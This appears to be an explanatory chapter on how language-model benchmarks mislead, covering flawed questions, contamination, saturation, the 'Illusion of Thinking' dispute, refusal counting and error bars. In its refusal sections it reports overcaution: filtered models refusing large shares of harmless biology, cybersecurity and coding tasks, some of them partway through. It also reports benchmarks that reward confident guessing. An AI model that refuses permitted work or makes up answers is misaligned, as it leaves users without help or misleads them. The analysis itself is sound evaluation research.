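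Balepur and colleagues checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks for writing errors. Questions from student exams had far fewer errors than questions written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. In HellaSwag, an automatically generated benchmark of common sense, every question broke at least two writing rules. Across the benchmarks, models answered 75% of the questions that broke two or more rules correctly, compared with 83% of the others. The gap suggests that low scores partly reflect confusing questions, though some of it may come from differences in subject matter.

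Earlier repairs to benchmarks often introduced new flaws. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write more wrong options, which makes guessing harder. BenchMarker found that the share of questions with implausible options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that was actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer is "zero", but the new options include "does not change". Part of the drop in scores on MMLU-Pro therefore comes from models choosing correct answers that are marked wrong.

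In GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, 4% of questions have several correct answers, down from 18% in the original, but 79% have inconsistent grammar, up from 68%. The researchers also asked three language models to fix the errors in TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

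### Contamination

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained benchmark questions or their answers. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. If a is its accuracy without contamination, c is the share of questions in its training data, and h is the chance that it recalls the answer to such a question when it would otherwise have missed it, then

observed accuracy = a + c × h × (1 − a)

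With c = 0.45 and h = 0.5, contamination adds nine points to the score of a model at 60% and about two points to that of a model at 90%. Contamination can therefore narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one even if both saw the same questions.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so most tests for contamination are indirect. Balepur and colleagues searched the web and found that 45% of the MMLU questions they checked were online with their answers. Models averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. Contamination could explain the gap, but the questions that people copy onto study sites may also be easier. On eight of the 12 benchmarks in the study, models did slightly worse on the questions that were online.

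Another test measures how closely each question resembles known training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, that found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar problems. Common problems may also be easier, so memorization probably doesn't explain all of this gap either.

Researchers can also compare scores on old and new questions. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better on the 2025 exam. This suggests that the models had seen the 2024 questions, but the evidence is weak because there are only 30 questions a year.

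One remedy is to keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check them. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without describing its contents or testing other companies' models. Mistakes can also last longer when questions are private. Many of the errors in FrontierMath, whose problems were unpublished, lasted for more than a year. A compromise is to keep publishing new questions with their dates, as the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench does, and to test each model only on those that appeared after its training. This requires a constant supply of new questions, whose difficulty may change from month to month.

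### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The test set has 10,000 images, so that score means about 13 mistakes, and a gap of 0.02 percentage points between two methods is a difference of two images.

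Near the maximum score, a large improvement in ability raises the score only slightly. In the Rasch model from the previous section, a gain in ability that takes one language model from 50% to 73% on equally difficult items takes another from 97% to only 98.9%. Most of the questions also stop helping to distinguish the models. If all the leading models solve the same 950 of 1,000 questions, their ranking depends on the other 50, which may test a skill that has little to do with the benchmark's subject.

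Harder questions are the remedy, but they cost more to write and are much harder to check. A new benchmark may also not stay difficult for long, as the rapid rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro showed.

### Keeping the questions a model failed

An easy way to make a benchmark harder is to keep only the questions that a current model gets wrong, but this makes that model look weaker than it is. Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each has a success rate of 90% on half of a large pool of questions and 10% on the other half, but A's weak half is independent of B's. The builder draws one sample per question from A and keeps the questions A fails. Nine tenths of these come from A's weak half, so A will score 18% on the benchmark, while B will still score 50%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the other model's score would fall too, but usually by less.

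Selecting questions against a panel of models, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam, spreads the disadvantage across the panel but still favours models outside it. Drawing questions at random from a defined set of tasks avoids the problem entirely, but many of the questions may be too easy for the best models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling.

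Some researchers have proposed repeating the selection as models improve, so that the benchmark never saturates. In each round, people search for questions that the latest model fails, and developers then train a new model. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds.

### All-or-nothing scoring

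Many tasks count as solved only if every step is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the task 35% of the time (0.9^10). Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 80% raises success on the whole task only from 0.1% to 11%, but raising it further to 95% brings success to 60%. On a chart of whole-task success, the model therefore seems to learn almost nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly.

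*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that on some tasks small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did well. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, scores jumped under measures such as exact match, but the probabilities the models gave to the right tokens rose smoothly with size.

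The argument explains some of the jumps but probably not all. The 2022 paper had already reported scores with partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists other tasks where they remain, including modular arithmetic. It also questions the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic. That measure counts how many tokens of an answer need changing, so 9,234 scores as nearly right when the correct answer is 1,234.

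Evaluators can avoid false jumps by also publishing the accuracy per step. This requires a way to score each step, and the result can make a model look more useful than it is. For a user who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly, a model that is 95% accurate per step succeeds only about 60% of the time.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a study that many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented it as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably on problems unlike their training data. The researchers avoided mathematics benchmarks because of contamination and instead used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, with a simulator checking every move.

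In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

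The researchers drew 25 samples per puzzle size from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The paper concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills and might be facing a fundamental limit.

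Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month. His strongest point was that some of the puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs, but the models got zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible sizes. They argued that their finding still held, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

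That defence doesn't hold for all models. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble when the boat held two, as in Apple's three-pair puzzle, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. Those large puzzles are long but simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So Apple's River Crossing results showed a weakness of particular models, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

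Lawsen also argued that long answers had exceeded the models' output limits, but this argument mostly failed. His first calculation assumed that a model had to repeat all its moves at every step, and he withdrew it after readers objected. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks needs only 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The limit does rule out puzzles with 13 or more disks, and Apple also dropped those, but the models were failing at around eight. Lawsen then suggested that the models were deliberately stopping early, and quoted a response in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid a long answer. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, so the models were making mistakes well before the end.

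Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen got better results when he asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The program is short and appears in many textbooks, so this shows that the models had learned the method, but not that they could carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves, as Apple's test required.

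The steep fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore real, but it doesn't require a failure of reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve five disks 73% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits the data poorly, because the errors aren't independent. In their own model, small inaccuracies in how a language model picks out the relevant earlier tokens build up over a long task, and it makes a mistake when their sum crosses a threshold. For one setting of their formula,

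accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. It stays high for a while and then drops quickly, even though the noise rate never changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, they gave the models an explicit rule for every move and labelled the disks randomly, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell just as it had in Apple's study, and the formula fitted the results well. Apple had also seen models fail when given the algorithm, and interpreted this as a failure to follow logical steps. Both explanations are consistent with those failures, but only the noise model predicts the shape of the fall in accuracy. The noise model is still incomplete, because it didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's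 results on ordinary addition until the researchers made Gemini use a fixed method.

If accumulated errors are the problem, correcting them along the way should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that does this by giving each move to a separate model call and voting on the result. The system completes the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This is strong evidence against a fundamental limit on what such models can do as part of a system. It is weaker evidence about a single long response, where the model has to detect its own mistakes.

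Accuracy still falls steeply in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and accuracy often dropped by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But they also note that on the Tower of Hanoi, a small constant error rate per move would produce a sharp collapse too, so the shape of the curve can't settle whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

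Models don't always reason less when puzzles get harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request once the Tower of Hanoi became too hard for it. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at restacking blocks and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan.

Apple's paper still shows that models often make a mistake when they must write out hundreds of dependent moves without tools, even when they know the method. This is a useful finding about reliability, but it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion about reasoning. Goedecke, a blogger, adds that researchers chose these puzzles because they are easy to make larger, and that models may reason better about mathematics or code than about toy puzzles.

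### Does the test measure what it names?

Goedecke's objection is about *construct validity*, or how well a score supports claims about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality, and reasoning can't be observed directly either.

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark builders ensure that their benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

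| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, which is common for ideas such as harmlessness. The reviewers' judgements were somewhat subjective. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

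The paper makes eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define what they want to measure, keep other skills such as formatting from affecting the score, choose a representative set of questions, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and justify their claim about what the benchmark measures. Reusing an exam can make the set of questions unrepresentative. AIME contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

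### Broken but fixable

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the familiar complaints that fixed test sets narrow research, that competition encourages gaming, and that results often don't carry over to the real world. Yet the field has made enormous progress by using benchmarks.

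Hardt argues that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. Agenda Bookshop's listing for his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A flaw that shifts every model's score by a similar amount makes the scores inaccurate but leaves the ranking intact. Hardt's group has also shown that when labellers are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per question and accept the errors.

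The BenchMarker audit partly supports this view. When Balepur and colleagues removed the contaminated questions, all ten models' scores fell slightly and their order stayed the same. When they removed the questions with two or more writing errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 slipped to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. GPT-5 stayed first in random selections of the same size. Gemini's lead was only 0.3 points, so rankings seem to hold despite many flaws unless the models' scores are close.

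## How refusals and missing answers are counted

A model rarely answers every question in a benchmark. It may refuse, reach its length limit or never receive the question, and whoever computes the score has to decide how to count the missing answers. That choice can affect results more than most flaws in the questions do. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA-Diamond under one rule for counting refusals and 94th under another.

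### Four kinds of missing answer

In a *refusal*, the model declines the task, usually on grounds of policy or safety. In an *abstention*, it writes that it doesn't know or would rather not guess. An *empty or cut-off output* has no final answer even though the model was working towards one. In Nordfors's first run, a length limit caused such outputs and roughly halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. A *technical failure*, such as a timeout or a dropped connection, happens outside the model.

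Blocks by safety filters are hard to place in this list. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, explains that separate programs screen every request to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI engineering. A flagged request never reaches the model, so the model hasn't refused it, but the customer still gets no answer from the model. The block is therefore a technical failure if the claim being tested is about the model's weights, but a refusal if the claim is about the product.

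A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological data, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun. The median refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. A grader that checks only the output files may count the unfinished work as an ordinary wrong answer.

The label on a missing answer also determines whether to retry. Retrying after a dropped connection is harmless because the first try gave no information about the model, but retrying after a refusal changes the measurement. If a model randomly refuses a question in 20% of samples, one retry cuts the recorded refusal rate to 4% and two retries cut it to 0.8%, while a user who asks once is still refused 20% of the time.

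According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm retries failed requests up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand, and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available provider blocks a question, the model's score may drop, though the firm considers the effect immaterial. Its rules vary by benchmark. A task that ends in an error scores zero on a test of office automation, while an agent that runs out of time on a programming test is graded on the code in its current state.

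### One set of results, several scores

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 20.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 70/100 | 70% |
| The evaluator drops refusals | 70/80 | 87.5% |
| A second model answers the refused questions and gets 12 right | 82/100 | 82% |
| Share of unsolved questions answered wrongly | 10/30 | 33% |

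If the model had answered every question, its accuracy would have been between 70% and 90%. Dropping the 20 refusals amounts to assuming that it would have got 17.5 of them right, the same rate as on the other questions. That is reasonable if refusals are random, but they usually cluster in a few subjects, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Dropping refusals also means that a model could score 100% by answering only the ten easiest questions correctly and refusing the rest.

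Repeated sampling makes the choice of rule more important. Suppose a single item has the same rates, so each sample is right 70% of the time, wrong 10% and a refusal 20%. Coverage at five samples is over 99% under either rule. But the chance that all five samples are correct is 17% if refusals count as wrong and 51% if the evaluator ignores them. If a filter instead blocks the same 20 of the 100 questions every time, coverage can never exceed 80%, however many samples the evaluator draws.

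### Claude Fable 5 and its substitutes

When the filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, an evaluator can have an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, which is called a *fallback*. The testing company Vals AI used fallbacks because Fable 5 refused so often, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also calculated the scores with every fallback counted as a failure, and did the same for the next version in September (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

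| Model and benchmark | With fallback answers | Fallbacks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA-Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |

The method in the first row moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 must therefore have refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions and answered at least 89% of the rest correctly, so its score of 55.56% mostly reflects how often filters blocked its answers rather than its scientific knowledge.

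Fable 5.1's run on SRE Bench (the initials usually stand for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) shows how much a score can depend on the counting rule. Other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that 60 tasks succeeded in total, 28 of them without help. The score is therefore 23% if all successes count, 11% if only unaided successes count, and 42% (28 of 67) if the tasks that received help are excluded altogether. The 42% may be too high, because the filters may have removed the harder tasks, and the 11% may be too low, because the fallback model may have taken over for only part of a task.

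Artificial Analysis (2026) kept fallback answers in its scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of questions that Fable 5's filters caught. With those answers included, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest, it contributed around 4 points, and counting the refusals as wrong would have cut the lead to about 3. If it got them all right, counting the refusals as wrong would have put Fable 5 slightly behind.

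A good way to check whether leaving out refused items makes a test easier is to score another model on the same subset. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed without Opus 4.8 taking over and 24.0% of all tasks, so the two sets were about equally hard for it. Fable 5 scored lower on both, with 22.8% on the first set and 22.0% overall, counting the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

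A stricter filter can lower a model's score even if the model stays the same, so a score for a filtered product needs a date as well as a model name. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5, then re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor, which runs the programming benchmark APEX-SWE, then measured 54.8%, about 10 points below the June result, though still the highest score on its leaderboard. Anthropic also had to update the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks, after changing another safeguard to hand requests to an Opus model.

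Sometimes the filtered product has no usable score. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's filters block the ProgramBench tasks, so the published results of 84% to 93% are for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and the public couldn't use it.

The right rule depends on the claim. A customer choosing a model for biology work should count refusals as failures, or count the fallback's answers if the product supplies them. An assessment of dangerous abilities must not treat a refusal as inability, because the model may still have the skill and a later version may refuse less. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score lets readers work out most of the other figures.

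### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep producing *hallucinations*, plausible statements that are false. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is small. If two models have the same knowledge but only one abstains when unsure, the one that always guesses will score higher on average. Tuning models for such benchmarks therefore favors guessing over abstaining.

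In a review of ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its rubric, an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair response containing an invented fact.

The same incentive appears in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and leads it to give more wrong answers in other subjects.

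Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

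Suppose a model gets 70 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 20. A second model has the same results on the 80 answered questions but guesses on the other 20 and gets 5 of them right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −20 | −150 |

At a threshold of 0.9, even the cautious model loses points, because only 87.5% of its answers were right. It should have abstained more. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold, as the instructions for some human exams state their penalties. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, and a good one could rank first at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on which model's usual rate of abstaining happens to suit it. Kalai and colleagues also want penalties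 in the main benchmarks, because one more specialised hallucination test would do little to offset the dozens of popular benchmarks that reward guessing.

The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers concede. Ideally it would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that varies between users. Penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. If 6.5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 93.5 under ordinary grading and 87 with a threshold of 0.5, but only 35 with a threshold of 0.9. At 0.9, each error in the key lowers the score by 10 points, compared with 1 under ordinary grading. High thresholds are therefore usable only on benchmarks whose answer keys have very few errors.

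It is possible to avoid picking a threshold by averaging over all of them, which is the approach in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model states its confidence p with each answer, and the answer counts as an abstention at every threshold above p. Multiplying all the points by 1 − t doesn't affect whether answering pays, so a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Adding these up over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to p, and doubling the result, gives

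reward for a correct answer = 1 − (1 − p)²

reward for a wrong answer = −p²

This reward is one point for a correct answer minus the *Brier score*, a standard penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2qp − p². This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its real confidence. Damani and colleagues added the same kind of term to their training reward and improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between confidence and results.

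On some items, abstaining is the right answer. MedCalc-Bench asks models to compute medical risk scores from patients' notes, but some notes lack the necessary information. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the benchmark's test labels are wrong or impossible to compute. Its corrected version of the benchmark gives models credit for abstaining when the score can't be computed. Grading against the original labels had understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points, though much of that gap came from ordinary errors in the answer key.

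### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its method. The model answers short factual questions without tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then labels each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct. Two of the resulting measures are

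net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score is the same as Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5. A model that never answers gets zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right, not among all the questions it answered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. So for every 100 questions it did not get fully right, the model gave about 4 wrong answers and 96 partial answers or abstentions.

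Claude Fable 5.2 looks different under the two ways of counting. Its net score of 67 is the best of any model, but its hallucination rate is about 57%. It gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 means it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate divides that 12% by the 21% it didn't get right. The model's entry also includes answers from a fallback model.

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it covers different questions for each model. For Fable 5.2 these are roughly the hardest fifth of the test, while for a weak model they are nearly the whole test. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A correct guess can even increase the rate. In the example with 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 abstentions, turning one abstention into a correct answer raises it from 10/30 to 10/29.

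This gives the firm's overall Intelligence Index an unstated confidence threshold for guessing, which rises with the model's ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. For the model with 70 right, guessing on one more question raises the index on average only if the guess has about an 80% chance of being right. For a model with 30 right, 10 wrong and 60 abstentions, a 44% chance is enough.

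Still, the gap between about 57% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon is far too large for the formula alone to explain. Someone who asks about an obscure fact and can't check the reply is much better off with a model that responds "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, though someone who can check may prefer the model that gets more questions right.

The "not attempted" label doesn't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a needless refusal. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates them by including both questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. The classifier labeled 67% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's outputs as policy refusals. The model may have refused that many ordinary questions,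 or the classifier may have mistaken "I can't answer that" for a policy refusal.

### Labelling a response as a refusal

Safety tests reverse the scoring because the desired response to a harmful request is a refusal. An empty response therefore counts in the model's favour unless testers label it as missing. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 10 and times out on 30. A tester could report that it did not comply with 90% of the requests, that it refused 60% of them, or that it refused 86% of those it responded to. Only the last two figures describe the model's refusals. The first also includes timeouts, so it would rise if the server timed out more often.

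The easiest way to label refusals is *phrase matching*, in which a program searches each response for wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". This method misses some refusals and wrongly flags some answers. For example, if a user asks why their night photographs are blurry, and the model says it is sorry to hear about the photographs and then explains tripods and shutter speeds, the program marks the response as a refusal because of the apology. It would also flag a note that the model wrote to help a user decline a wedding invitation, since such a note is likely to contain "I'm sorry, but I can't".

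Another user might send a picture of wild mushrooms and ask which ones are edible. The model replies that the local mushroom society checks finds in person every autumn and welcomes beginners. The program counts this as compliance because the reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases, but the user still doesn't know which mushrooms are edible. A longer list of phrases catches more refusals, but it also mistakes helpful answers for refusals more often.

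The alternatives use the whole response. A *trained classifier* learns from examples labelled by people. It is fast and repeatable, but it can misclassify responses from a new model that declines in a different style. A language model acting as judge can follow written definitions, but it has the same weaknesses as judges of correctness. Researchers usually check both methods against human raters, though raters disagree about borderline cases.

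Early benchmarks used different labels. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) combined 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones and sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Many of its safe prompts contain an alarming word with an innocent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, which is too many for people to label every response.

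*StrongREJECT* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the opposite error, in which graders credit a model with harmful compliance although the response is vague or useless. Its judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is zero for a refusal and otherwise

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A response with the top rating on both scales scores 1, and one with middling ratings on both scores 0.5. A grader that only checks for refusals would treat the two as equally serious.

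Two graders can report the same refusal rate and still disagree about which responses are refusals. Suppose each labels 8 of 100 responses as refusals, but they have only 4 of those in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 responses, but on only 4 of the 12 that at least one of them called a refusal. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.46. When refusals are rare, raw agreement is almost always high because both graders label nearly everything as compliance. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on the refusals themselves, and check it again for each new model.

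### Partial help and harmless requests

Many responses answer part of a request and decline the rest. For example, a user might ask for a week's meal plan, a shopping list and advice on adjusting a medicine, and the model might provide the first two but suggest asking a pharmacist about the medicine. Suppose that out of 100 harmless requests, a model fully answers 80, partly answers 12 and refuses 8. Its rate of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that it declines, is 8% if partial answers count as help and 20% if they count as refusals. Readers can calculate both rates only if the benchmark reports partial answers separately.

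Even the three labels don't record which part of a request the model left out, and this matters. If a request asks for advice on medicine and a shopping list, declining the advice may be the best response, but declining the shopping list would be silly. A response to a harmful request can open with a warning and then provide everything, so a grader that gives half credit for the warning would understate the danger.

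Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests but is useless for harmless ones. The harmless requests also need to resemble real ones. Anthropic told Artificial Analysis' readers to expect fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis recorded them in about 8% of its benchmark tasks. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be correct, since most people rarely ask about either subject, but a biologist who relied on the 5% figure would encounter far more refusals than expected.

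## How much of a score difference is chance

If one model scores 70% on a 30-problem contest and another scores 77%, they are two problems apart. A second run or a different set of 30 problems could easily reverse that order. Drawing more samples per problem reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation that comes from the choice of problems.

### The draw of questions and the draw of answers

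Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. The draw may happen to suit the model. The model's answers are a random draw too. For M items and k samples per item,

variance of the score = B/M + W/(M × k)

B is the variance of the success rate across items. W is the average across items of the variance of one right-or-wrong result, which is p(1 − p) for an item with success rate p. The standard error is the square root of the total.

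With one sample per item, B and W add up to a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy the sum is 0.21, so the standard error on 30 problems is √(0.21/30), or 8.4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 54% to 86%.

The effect of extra samples depends on how the 0.21 divides between B and W. B's share of the total equals the correlation between two attempts at the same item, usually written ρ. The attempts correlate because the item's difficulty is the same for both, so if one is right, the item is probably easy and the other is likely to be right too. With ρ = 0.45, B is 0.0945 and W is 0.1155.

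| Samples per item | Standard error, for similar problems in general | Standard error, for these 30 problems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 4 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.6 | 0 |

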